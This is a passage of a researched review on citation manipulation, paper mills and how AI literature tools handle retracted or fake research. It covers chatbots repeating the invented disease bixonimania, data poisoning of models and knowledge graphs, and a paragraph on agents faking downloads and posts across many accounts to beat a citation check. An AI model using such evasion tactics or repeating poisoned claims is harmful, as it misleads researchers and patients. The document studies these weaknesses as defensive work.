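Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis (2021), in *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric*, reached a similar result by comparing articles from the same issue of the same journal. In 253 of 450 matched groups, the typical retracted article had a higher score than the typical unretracted one, and in 57 it had a lower score. The median difference was only half a point. A few papers became very popular, but most got little attention whether or not a journal later retracted them.

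These comparisons do not show that false findings spread better than true ones, because faulty papers may be more likely to be retracted if they are widely read. A retraction usually begins when somebody notices a fault, which is more likely when a paper has 5,000 readers than when it has 50.

*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. Among 15,461 retracted articles, those with many mentions in the news or on X were retracted sooner than similar articles with none. But mistakes were a reason for retraction in 61% of the articles with heavy news coverage and 32% of the comparison group, and journals tend to retract articles faster for mistakes than for misconduct. Attention may speed up retraction, or the faults in newsworthy papers may be easier to establish.

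### Attention after retraction

Mentions of a paper often increase when a journal retracts it, because people discuss the retraction. After removing posts about the retractions, Peng and colleagues found that retracted papers had no more mentions than the comparison papers. Retraction does not explain this result, because most of the retracted papers had already stopped getting attention. In the month before retraction, 93.6% of them had no mentions.

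Some claims continue to circulate after the paper is retracted. Serghiou and colleagues describe a retracted article that concluded that branding on school lunches could encourage children to eat healthier food. It gained 743 tweets after its retraction, and 742 were retweets of a sentence saying that stickers make children choose fruit over cookies. None was negative. A tweet count would show a sharp rise in interest, although the tweets repeated a withdrawn finding.

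Wikipedia editors are also slow to react to retractions. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition and found that 71.6% needed correction, because editors had added them either before the retraction or afterwards without a warning. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Editors tended to correct them sooner if the paper had attracted more attention on X before its retraction, and later if it had more academic citations.

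Retraction did not reliably reduce academic influence either. Zheng and colleagues found that articles with many news mentions after retraction gained citations faster than before. Some of these citations may criticise the articles or discuss the retraction, but the study did not separate them from citations by authors unaware of it.

### Paper-mill and machine-written papers

The studies of retracted papers are only indirect evidence about mill papers, because they don't group papers by whether a mill or a language model produced them. Zheng and colleagues also left out cases where one notice retracted several articles, which probably excluded many mill papers.

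The closest evidence comes from the reasons for retraction. Serghiou and colleagues found that only about 5% of retracted articles had an Altmetric score above 20. These popular articles were most often retracted for unreliable results. The rest were most often retracted for fake peer review, which often points to organised fraud, and one journal had retracted 103 articles at once for this reason. This suggests that most mill papers attract little online attention, which makes sense if their buyers want an indexed publication rather than readers.

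Some of the suspected machine-written papers that Haider and colleagues found on Google Scholar had also spread on social platforms. But a lack of attention is useless as a warning sign because it is so common. Of the 9.1 million Web of Science papers from 2017 to 2021 that Arroyo-Machado and colleagues started with, 59% had no recorded mention on Twitter.

### Checking citations against downloads

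Downloads are a better check on citations than posts are, because authors normally open a paper before they cite it. For example, the Hindawi article with 107 citations had only 62 downloads, which helped expose the citation count as false. Besançon and colleagues note that the journal's website got this count from Altmetric, which had taken it from publishers and Crossref.

The check compares a paper's downloads with the number its citations would predict:

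expected downloads = citations × typical downloads per citation for similar papers

If papers of the same age in the same journal typically have 30 downloads per citation, an article with 107 citations should have about 3,210 downloads, so 62 downloads is far too few. Having many downloads but few citations is usually not suspicious, since a new paper can be downloaded thousands of times before anyone has had time to cite it.

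Even a shortage of downloads can have an innocent cause, such as most readers using a free copy on a preprint server. If planted citations are rare, many flags will be false alarms, as with the text screen for paper-mill articles. A mismatch is a good reason to open the citing papers, as Besançon and colleagues did, but it does not prove manipulation.

The check works best against someone who has faked only one number. At 30 downloads per citation, a citation mill that plants 50 citations would also need about 1,500 downloads. These would have to come from many places over several months to look natural, and a suspicious observer might also expect some saves and posts. Faking each extra signal costs money and adds another chance to make a mistake.

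But many distorted records would pass the check without any faked downloads. A mill article with 11 citations, the median that Candal-Pedreira and colleagues found, would need about 330 downloads at the same rate, and researchers who think it is genuine might download it that often. The check would also miss a scheme that gave one false citation to each of several thousand papers.

Automated agents could make the check much less useful. A simple script can download a paper 1,500 times, but a website can discard repeated requests from one address. Agents that use many addresses, wait between visits, save the paper and write varied posts would be harder to distinguish from readers. If one operator produced both the citations and the downloads, their agreement would no longer be independent evidence. The Hindawi case does not test the check against such an operator, because there is no sign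 that anyone faked its downloads.

Altmetric's rules make some kinds of faking less effective. A paper added to 20 Wikipedia articles gets the same 3 points as a paper added to one, and repeated posts from one account can count for less. New accounts that each post only once could avoid the repetition penalty. Matching the hypothetical paper's score of 37 would take 148 posts at the minimum weight, which software running many accounts could easily produce.

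News coverage and policy citations are harder to fake because a journalist or official normally has to choose to mention the paper, but they are too rare to be a general check. Only 6.6% of the retracted articles that Zheng and colleagues studied had any news mentions, and most legitimate papers also have none.

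## AI tools that search, rank and summarize papers

Literature tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Scopus AI find papers on a question and write an answer with references, and chatbots that search the web can do much the same. These tools rely on many of the records described so far, so a retracted paper or a bought citation can affect the answer even if the reader never looks at a citation count.

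### From index to answer

Most of these tools work in five stages, an arrangement that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

| Stage | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Stores records of papers, sometimes with full text | Phantom entries, paper-mill articles, missing retraction notices |
| Retrieval | Finds papers that resemble the question | A preference for certain wording, including machine-written text |
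| Ranking | Puts the papers in order and keeps the top ones | Bought citations and inflated impact factors, if the tool uses them |
| Reading | Passes abstracts or extracts to a language model | Warnings and weak methods that lie outside the extract |
| Synthesis | Writes an answer and attaches references | Lost retraction flags, or copies of one claim that look like agreement |

*MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) is a tool that takes the name of a material and reports how the magnetic moments inside it are arranged. It searches Semantic Scholar, Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, drops papers from suspicious publishers, and reads up to 20 free full texts. Before MagTrace answers, a program checks the publisher and retraction status of every cited paper. If a paper fails the check, the language model gets one chance to replace it.

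MagTrace also gives each result a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its instructions put the most weight on agreement between independent research groups, followed by how recent the papers are and the quality of the journals. Citation counts, authors' affiliations, funding and peer review can change the score only slightly. Fifty bought citations should therefore make little difference. An inflated impact factor could matter more, because the tool looks up journals' citation metrics. Several articles from one paper mill could distort the score most if the model counted them as independent confirmation.

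### A disease invented to test chatbots

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints about it to test whether language models would filter out the false information.

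Anyone who read the preprints could tell they were fake. At least one included the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the preprints listed funding from the "Galactic Triad" and included thanks to colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise.

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, which encourages a chatbot to treat it as real. The answers to questions that described only discoloured eyelids and blue light are more worrying, because the chatbot introduced the false diagnosis itself.

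The dates make it doubtful that the preprints caused these first answers. The first blog post appeared in mid-March, the first preprint on 26 April and the second on 6 May. The April answers came before the second preprint and at most a few days after the first, so the chatbots may have relied on the blog posts. If they did, they probably found the posts by searching the web, because companies do not normally retrain a model within weeks. In that case, the early answers are evidence of how easily false information gets through a search, and weaker evidence about training data.

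A study of dark skin around the eyes, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, also cited one of the preprints. The journal retracted the study in March 2026 after *Nature* asked about it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The researchers who cited the preprint may have found it through a chatbot, but there is no public evidence of this. Either way, neither they nor the reviewers seem to have read it carefully.

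OpenAI told *Nature* that its technology had become better at "providing safe, accurate medical information", which is a reasonable objection to using answers from 2024 as evidence about later models. But ChatGPT's answers were still inconsistent in March 2026. One answer to *Nature* described bixonimania as probably "a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and another a few days later described the disease as real.

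Repeating the question now would be a poor test of whether a chatbot can detect a new fake that nobody has exposed. The hoax has had wide news coverage, and several chatbots began giving correct answers after *Nature* reported it. A correct answer today shows only that a chatbot can find a well-known correction.

### Chatbots and retracted papers

Retracted papers should be easier to handle, because the publisher has already announced that they are unreliable. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications and asked which had been retracted. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and 50 were papers of his that had not been retracted. The other 32 were by other people named J. Boldt.

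On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of those by the other Boldts, which suggests that they based their answers partly on the author's reputation. If a chatbot with a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5% checked 100 references, two of which were retracted, it would find one retracted paper and wrongly flag about four valid ones.

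Retraction Watch also reports on a study in which Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 articles that journals had retracted or critics had questioned. They submitted each article 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or the concerns. They asked for an evaluation, though, so ChatGPT might have had information about some of the problems without including it.

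Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models whether 161 articles had been retracted. All the articles had attracted a lot of online attention and had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models ran without web access and were given only titles and abstracts. They described 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted, often on the grounds that the text did not mention a retraction. Their answers therefore seem to have been based on the text provided instead of the training data.

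The models did better than chance, which would have produced less than one article that all three correctly recognised. They agreed correctly on 14. But their explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right. False alarms were rare, at 0.11% of usable answers about valid articles when the models had the full text. The chatbots in Metze's study had much higher rates, perhaps because the question they were asked implied that some papers on the list were retracted.

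Training data help explain the poor results. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. The collection did not mention the retraction for 79% of a sample of these papers. About 22% of the retraction notices cited a paper mill or manipulated peer review, which would be roughly 2,700 papers.

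Gracia also tested whether labels help, using passages of European Union law that officials had later corrected. When shown the original and corrected versions side by side, five models chose the corrected one 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. When each version carried a date and a label saying which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The test was easy because the label nearly gave away the answer. Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool used in the study, and an AI model did most of the checking. Still, the result suggests that models can use a clear warning.

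### Where the warning gets lost

A tool with web access may still fail to find or mention a retraction. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted articles, ten highly cited and five recently retracted. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary, and then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

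ChatGPT 5 did best, giving five correct answers for eight of the 15 articles. The other general chatbots did so for four to seven articles, and three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. In the topic overviews, Copilot included two of the retracted articles without a warning, while SciSpace included eight.

The scoring was strict, since one wrong answer out of five meant failure. The overview figures may also overstate the performance of tools that happened not to find the retracted article. Companies have since replaced some of the tested models, so the exact scores are out of date. Even so, the research tools' poor results are a reason not to assume that a specialised product is safer.

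In a June 2025 test quoted by beSpacific, *MIT Technology Review* asked AI tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit referred to 5 of the papers, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17. Typical questions would turn up far fewer retracted papers, because the testers chose these questions to find them.

In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Tay investigated why the warnings disappear by comparing two retracted papers from 2020, one retracted after wide publicity and the other quietly. Ai2 ScholarQA mentioned the publicised retraction but summarised the quietly retracted paper as if it were valid. The tool apparently drew its information about the first retraction from other papers that discussed it, and nobody had discussed the second.

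Undermind, by contrast, missed the famous retraction but caught the little-publicized one, because only that paper's record had "RETRACTED" in the title. Scite marked retracted papers in its ordinary search results, but its AI assistant summarised the famous paper without a warning, even though Scite's index listed it as retracted.

AI tools can also fail to mention that an uploaded paper has been retracted. Tay gave ChatGPT, Gemini and several research tools a copy of a retracted paper with "RETRACTED" printed across its pages. They summarised it without mentioning the retraction unless Tay asked. Scopus AI and Web of Science's research assistant exclude retracted papers from searches, but this doesn't help when a user uploads one.

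These are one librarian's trials with a few papers, so they cannot show how often each tool fails, but they do show that a better language model would not fix every failure. Gracia found that OpenAlex had flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in a random sample. A program can look up that flag and add a warning to the answer without relying on the language model's judgement. This works only for retracted papers, though, and most known mill papers have not been retracted.

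### Retrieval and machine-written text

Many search systems, called dense retrievers, convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Researchers have found that some dense retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written passages with the same meaning.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of this preference in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets, several of them scientific. Each dataset contained human passages and machine-written versions of them. The researchers compared how much of the top five results came from each source, giving more weight to higher positions.

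Five of the retrievers had been trained mainly on questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. These five favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance. The other eight had mixed preferences. When the team gave three of those eight the same kind of training, they shifted toward machine-written text.

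The preference for machine-written passages was slight in two of the scientific datasets, where they made up about 51% to 54% of the weighted top five results. An even split would be 50%. In a collection of coronavirus research, they made up 57% to 67%.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found a similar shift with scientific claims. They tested how well a retriever called Contriever put the right passage first. Before training on marked passages, it scored 27.7 for human-written text and 22.7 for machine-written text. After training, it scored 24.0 for human-written text and 31.0 for machine-written text. Training on machine-written passages also produced a strong preference for machine-written text, which could become a problem as language models produce more of the available training text.

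Huang and colleagues think retrievers favour machine-written text because it shares features with the passages that people mark as relevant in training data. Both tend to be more predictable than other passages and to use slightly more specific words, so a retriever can learn to associate these features with relevance. However, predictability was only weakly related to the retrievers' scores, and Xion and Nejdl found that it barely explained the preference. Training is clearly involved, but it is still uncertain exactly which features matter.

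Huang and colleagues reduced the preference by choosing training passages more carefully and by removing part of the numerical representation afterwards. Older keyword-matching systems don't have a consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

These experiments compared passages with the same meaning, so they do not show that retrievers rank false claims above true ones. A bias toward AI-written text would also not necessarily help paper mills more than honest authors, since Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in most recent biomedical papers. It would more likely disadvantage older papers and those written without a chatbot.

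### The preference for highly cited work

Language models also tend to cite papers that are already highly cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined the real papers that ten models cited in four fields. The typical paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with field medians of between 50 and 100. The preference for highly cited work was strongest in two versions of GPT-5 and weakest in the two models that invented the most references.

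It is fairer to compare the references that models choose with those that researchers choose for similar texts than with the field median. Human authors also cite famous papers more often than obscure ones, so the typical entry in a human bibliography would be well above the median too. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments by Algaba and colleagues, who found that models amplify the human preference for highly cited papers and prestigious journals. The models also favoured recent papers and short titles.

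Evidence from published work is less clear. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with fabricated references gave more of their real citations to prominent researchers. But Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors cited slightly less-cited papers after they began using language models. Many of those authors may have used the models to improve their writing and found their references in other ways. The references a model chooses therefore do not reliably predict what authors cite, unless authors accept its suggestions without searching further.

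### How bought citations can attract real ones

If tools and readers favour papers with high citation counts, bought citations can attract genuine ones. In a hypothetical example, two equally good papers have 10 real citations each, and one also has 50 bought citations. Other researchers then add 20 new citations. Half of these are split equally between the papers, because the researchers judge the work itself. The other half are split in proportion to the existing counts.

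| | Honest paper | Paper with bought citations |
|---|---|---|
| Citations at the start | 10 | 60 |
| From the 10 shared equally | 5 | 5 |
| From the 10 shared in proportion | 10 × 10/70 = 1.4 | 10 × 60/70 = 8.6 |
| New citations | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| Total afterwards | 16.4 | 73.6 |

The second paper gains more than twice as many new citations as the first, although the papers are equally good. If a database removed the 50 bought citations, the second paper would still have 23.6 citations and the first 16.4. The remaining difference of about seven consists of citations by honest authors, so fraud checks would not remove it.

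In another round of 20 citations, the honest paper would get 6.8 and the other paper 13.2. The other paper's share of new citations slowly falls because half of the citing authors ignore the counts, but the gap between the totals keeps growing. The result depends heavily on what proportion of authors follow the counts. If all of them did, the honest paper would get only 2.9 citations in the first round, and if none did, each paper would get 10. Nobody has measured this proportion for AI literature tools.

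Citation counts can also affect papers that nobody has cited yet. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, used nearly three million arXiv papers to build a model that predicts citations from a paper's title, abstract and date. For papers from early 2021, the correlation between the predicted ranking and the actual ranking by citations over five years was 0.62 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The correlation was lower, at 0.47, for PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers.

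The model does not use authors' names or journals, so it cannot favour a famous laboratory directly. But it still treats past citations as the correct answer. If a citation ring inflated the counts of papers on one topic, the model could learn to predict high impact for other work on that topic.

Two features of MIRAI limit this danger. It counts only citations between arXiv papers, which excludes citations planted in obscure journals or on ResearchGate. It also uses the logarithm of the count, so adding 50 bought citations to a paper with 10 real ones raises its training score only from 2.4 to 4.1.

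Li and Jacobson also used MIRAI to help generate research ideas. In comparisons judged by a language model, these ideas beat those produced without MIRAI by a ratio of four to three. This is weak evidence that the ideas would lead to better research, since it rests on a language model's judgments. If researchers or funders followed such predictions, the favoured papers would get more attention and probably more citations, which would make the predictions look more accurate than they were.

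### Whether errors grow from stage to stage

A small bias at each stage of a tool could add up to a large one. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, makes this argument about AI systems that read papers, propose hypotheses and judge the results. The literature already makes science look too successful, because journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Chauhan measures the problem as follows:

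null result gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or can be replicated

In psychology, about 36% of a sample of 100 studies could be replicated. If the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan then supposes that retrieval, writing and automated evaluation multiply the bias by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined factor of about 2.2.

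Those three multipliers are assumptions loosely based on other research, not measurements of a working system, so the figure of 2.2 should not be treated as a finding. The definition also requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the calculation can only show a bias that grows or stays the same, although a tool that deliberately searched for failed replications could reduce it. The argument is still a good reason to measure each stage.

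### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

One proposed defence is to compare a model's answers with a separate store of medical facts. A 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* tested this against data poisoning, in which someone plants false statements in a model's training text. The researchers screened the model's output against a medical knowledge graph and caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

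This is a strong result if the graph is accurate. But the experiment by Yang and colleagues showed that such graphs can be contaminated too, and an answer that repeats a false claim in the graph will pass.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 harmful statements, and 200 of them repeat false claims that are also in the graph. If the screen misses all 200 and catches 91.9% of the other 800, it catches about 735 of the 1,000, or 73.5%. The number 200 is invented, and the real overlap could be much smaller.

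The check is most useful when the graph and the model have different sources. A graph that specialists built by hand from clinical trials might not contain a paper mill's claims about an obscure gene. But it would also lack new discoveries, so the check could flag a true statement because the graph was out of date.

### What a tool can learn from the full text

The best reason for optimism about AI tools is that they can read papers, whereas citation counts contain no information about a paper's content. *OpenScholar*, a question-answering system for science described in *Nature* in February 2026, for example, searches 45 million open-access papers and bases its answers on what it finds.

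In the earlier preprint, *OpenScholar* (2024), GPT-4o often gave inaccurate or nonexistent citations when answering the same kinds of questions, but OpenScholar did better. Sixteen scientists also compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 written by experts. According to Sun and Peng, its citations are as accurate as human experts'.

Accuracy here means that the cited paper exists and supports the sentence, not that the paper is right. If a mill article reports that a drug shrinks tumours, a sentence that repeats the claim and cites the article has an accurate citation, even if the experiment never happened. A human expert who trusted the article would make the same mistake.

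MagTrace tests more directly what reading adds. Sun and Peng asked the same language model about 18 materials in three ways and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.548 from memory, 0.676 with the abstracts from a single search, and 0.839 as the full agent. With the abstracts, it usually identified the right general type of magnetism, but 85% of those answers lacked an essential detail about how the pattern repeats through the material.

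The full agent also made fewer citation errors. Of the citations that the researchers could check, 7% had an abstract that contradicted the claim, compared with 17% when the model answered from memory. The full agent's overall score was higher partly because the scoring rewarded valid citations and only the full agent was told to exclude retracted papers and suspicious publishers. The test also covered only 18 materials and used published papers as the answer key. It shows that reading papers helps a tool report the literature correctly, but not that the tool can spot a fraudulent paper.

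Current models may be poor at that second task. Thelwall asked the same three models whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. All three reported errors in most of the articles, and one did so for at least 97% of the articles from every journal. Some of the supposed errors were trivial and others did not exist. A tool that flags nearly every paper does not help readers find the bad ones.

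Simpler checks are more promising because they require comparison instead of judgement. A tool that read the bixonimania preprints in full could have found the sentence saying that the paper was made up. A tool could also check whether an article discusses the works in its reference list. Two of the papers in which Ibrahim and colleagues bought citations mentioned none of their references in the text. Those references still count fully as citations, but a tool that reads the papers could ignore them.

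## Whether filters and new indicators can repair the counts

A tool that reads papers could ignore some worthless references. Most proposed repairs instead keep the counts and change which journals, people or citations go into them. A well-known argument predicts that such repairs will wear out:

1. Rewards depend on a published indicator.
2. People can raise the indicator without doing the thing it stands for.
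3. Machine-written papers make raising it cheap.
4. Therefore, the indicator loses its value as evidence.

### The argument from Goodhart and Campbell

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased this in its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in the 1970s, and added that the activity being measured also suffers. Pressure to raise test scores, for example, can make teaching worse and the scores less informative.

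Good evidence supports the first premise, though rewards differ between countries and institutions. Most respondents to the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues consider citations when they judge candidates. *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), by a working group of two international mathematical organisations, cites press reports that some Saudi universities paid Spanish scientists to misstate their main employer. Such payments make sense only if a university gains something from being linked to highly cited scientists.

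The experiments with invented authors support the second premise for Google Scholar. *Detection of the papermilling behavior* (Podlubny, 2025) shows that even in Clarivate's selective database, a mathematics paper from 2025 needed only three citations to be in the top 1% for its field and year, while one from 2015 needed 92. Self-citations counted, so a group could get a new paper into the top 1% by citing it in three of the group's other papers.

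The third premise is only partly true. Chatbots have made fake text cheaper, but it was already almost free when Labbé generated Ike Antkare's articles in 2010. In a selective index, the harder part is getting a paper past an editor. In *Authorship-for-Sale*, Dominy (2026) puts the price of a machine-written paper in a fake journal at a few hundred dollars, and of first authorship on a paper already accepted by a legitimate journal at several thousand.

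Even if all three premises are true, an indicator can lose some value and still be useful. How much it loses depends partly on how rare a high score is among weak researchers who do not cheat. The table compares two hypothetical tests: an ordinary h-index threshold for promotion and a list of top-cited researchers.

| | Promotion threshold | Elite list |
|---|---|---|
| Strong researchers who pass | 60% | 5% |
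| Weak researchers who pass honestly | 10% | 0.1% |
| Other weak researchers who cheat their way in | 20% | 1% |
| All weak researchers who pass | 28% | 1.1% |
| Strong researchers' advantage without cheating | 6 times | 50 times |
| Strong researchers' advantage with cheating | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |

Cheating is 20 times rarer in the second column but does more damage there, so elite lists are likely to fail before ordinary averages do.

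Clarivate's list of Highly Cited Researchers in mathematics seems to fit this pattern. The working group cites Edward Dunne, then executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, who analysed the 89 people on the 2019 list. Only five had won any of 29 major mathematics prizes. The most common employer was a Taiwanese medical university with no mathematics programme. However, none of the 89 worked in algebra or geometry, while the most common fields among winners of those prizes were algebraic geometry and number theory. Different citation habits across fields could therefore explain much of the mismatch. The comparison is better evidence that the list was a poor measure of mathematical influence than that the people on it had cheated.

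### Selective indexes and cloned journals

One repair is to count only citations from journals that have passed a review. This would have defeated many of the schemes on Google Scholar. Scopus lacked 96% of the citations that Google Scholar listed for the five suspicious authors in the Abu Dhabi study.

But cloned journals have entered Scopus too. Orduña-Malea (2025) reports in *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* that some operators of cloned journals posed as the real editors and persuaded Scopus managers to link to the counterfeit websites. In a few cases, databases also indexed articles from the fake sites. Brainard reported in *Science* in 2023 that Scopus had listed hundreds of such papers. The fraud sometimes came to light because a journal appeared to publish more articles than its schedule allowed.

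Scopus began removing the links once it knew about them, but deciding what to do with the articles is harder. Some authors did sound research and paid a fee, typically €500 to €2,000, to what they thought was the real journal. Others knew nobody would review their work. Deleting every article would penalise both groups, and keeping them would give both credit for a review that never happened.

Passing a general index's review is also weak evidence of a journal's quality in a specialist field. In a 2023 journal ranking based on Scopus data, the mathematicians' working group found that about 20% of the journals in the top two quartiles for general mathematics were missing from zbMATH Open, an index edited by mathematical organisations. Some of these journals had little to do with mathematics, and others were of poor quality. An index run by specialists may be more reliable, but building one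 for every field would be expensive.

The main objection to stricter selection is that it excludes honest work. Florath (2026), in *Aletheia-Probe*, warns that the main journal lists, including Scopus, focus heavily on English-language and Western journals. Legitimate journals in Portuguese, Arabic or Indonesian are therefore more likely to be missing. Florath describes this as a known limitation but does not measure it. Studies cited by Šamárek and Martinek (2026), in *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network*, found that OpenAlex covers non-Western research better than Scopus does.

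A university that switches to a stricter index to stop fraud can lose all the citation evidence of a researcher's influence. Suppose an agricultural scientist in Brazil has 12 papers in Portuguese, each with 12 citations from other regional journals. The scientist's h-index is 12 in an index that covers those journals and zero in a stricter one that doesn't.

### Lists of predatory journals

A blacklist names journals to avoid. Several organisations publish one, and Florath's free tool, Aletheia-Probe, checks many lists at once. In the version used for a large study in 2026, nine lists could provide evidence that a journal was predatory, eight could provide evidence that it was legitimate, and three programs that analyse publication data could provide either. Each piece of evidence has a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tool calls a journal predatory only if it is on at least one blacklist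 and its predatory scores add up to more than its legitimate ones. A journal with one predatory score of 0.9 and two legitimate scores of 0.8 and 0.7 would not get the label, because 0.9 is less than 1.5.

*Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) ran the tool on the bibliographies of 167,727 papers posted on arXiv in 2025. Of 8.7 million cited references, 5,911 (0.068%) were to a journal or conference on at least one blacklist. The tool was able to classify 4.3 million references and labeled 2,197 of them (0.051%) predatory. About 1.15% of the papers had at least one reference labeled predatory.

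These percentages depend heavily on the choice of lists. An Algerian government list accounted for 69.8% of the blacklist matches, but the other sources supported a predatory verdict for only 19.8% of its matches. That share was 98.0% for the best-supported list and zero for three small lists. Adding one more source, a log of journals that the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) had removed for bad practice, would have raised the number of predatory verdicts from 2,197 to 6,056.

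Blacklists can also harm journals that have been cloned. The Algerian list includes a *Journal of Scientific Computing*, apparently a clone of the respected journal of the same name. Matching by name gave the real journal 1,719 of the 5,911 blacklist matches. In this case, votes that the journal was legitimate outweighed the mistaken matches. But 19.6% of the references first judged predatory had been matched to a blacklist entry with a different serial number. Florath corrected for this, but only where a reference included a serial number, and most did not.

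The study did not test the labels against human judgement. That would be a large job, and there is little evidence that human judges are reliable at this task. Florath cites a review of 93 checklists for spotting predatory journals that gave no reliability figure for any of them. Automated judgement has problems too. A 2025 AI model that identifies questionable journals from their websites and publication data had a reported false-positive rate of around 24%, and its developers said experts must check the results.

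The low percentages suggest that blacklisting would barely change most citation totals, at least in the fields arXiv covers. Even a true share ten times as high would be under 1% of references. Computer science supplied 58% of the papers, so the result is weak evidence about medicine. A blacklist also misses mill papers in reputable journals, the ones mills' customers most want.

### Clarivate's exclusions

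Clarivate also excludes people from its list of Highly Cited Researchers. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025) reports that Clarivate excluded 500 people over integrity concerns in 2022, 1,000 in 2023, more than 2,000 in 2024 and 2,400 in 2025. The 2025 list named 6,868 people. If everyone excluded that year would otherwise have qualified, Clarivate rejected about a quarter of the candidates. Clarivate applied its criteria more widely each year, so the rise in exclusions doesn't necessarily mean more cheating.

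The latest list, from November 2026, gives 7,090 awards to 6,802 people. Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026) does not report how many people the company excluded. The warning signs it describes include extreme self-citation, an implausible number of papers, and getting more than half of one's citations from co-authors. Clarivate also ignores highly cited papers by people it excluded in earlier years, so an honest co-author can lose credit for a paper too.

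Mathematics shows why Clarivate needs filters and how far they can go. In 2023, Clarivate dropped the whole field from the list, explaining that mathematicians publish and cite relatively little and are divided among many specialties, so a small group can distort the results by citing one another. David Pendlebury, Clarivate's head of research analysis, told Retraction Watch that one topic had come to dominate the category, with "all the markings of people gaming". Dropping the field stopped this, but also denied honest mathematicians recognition for two years.

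The category returned in 2025 with 65 names, and has 60 in 2026. According to Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), before counting, analysts now remove papers that would distort the results. In 2025, Clarivate asked the mathematician Domingo Docampo to check its selections with a separate algorithm that accounts for the quality of the citing work. The two methods agreed, which is some evidence that the new list contains few manipulators. The check covered only people who remained after filtering, so it can't show whether the filters also removed honest researchers.

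Filters can wrongly exclude researchers. In 2026, Clarivate began setting a separate paper limit for each field, and more clinical researchers qualified as a result. Some of them would presumably have failed the earlier test only because medical researchers tend to publish a lot. Clarivate says an exclusion for exceeding the limit is not an accusation of misconduct, but a university that pays attention to the list may not make that distinction.

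Clarivate keeps its exact thresholds secret so that people can't aim just below them. This weakens the first premise of the Goodhart argument, because nobody can target a number they don't know. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the decisions. Clarivate does not review individual cases on request, so a researcher who disagrees with an exclusion has little basis for contesting it.

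Another approach is to publish the warning signs and leave the judgement to readers. *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"* (Ioannidis, 2026) describes a database of top-cited scientists that shows each person's scores with and without self-citations, their retracted papers, and the ratio of citations to citing papers. A high ratio can expose citations planted in blocks. The 50 citations that Ibrahim and colleagues bought came from five papers, a ratio of 10, while an author whom no paper cites more than once has a ratio of 1. But people may look only at the ranking, and Ioannidis complains that some websites present the data as "absolute evidence of excellence".

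### Podlubny's integrity index

Podlubny proposes a new indicator to discourage people from publishing too much:

integrity index = h-index ÷ number of papers

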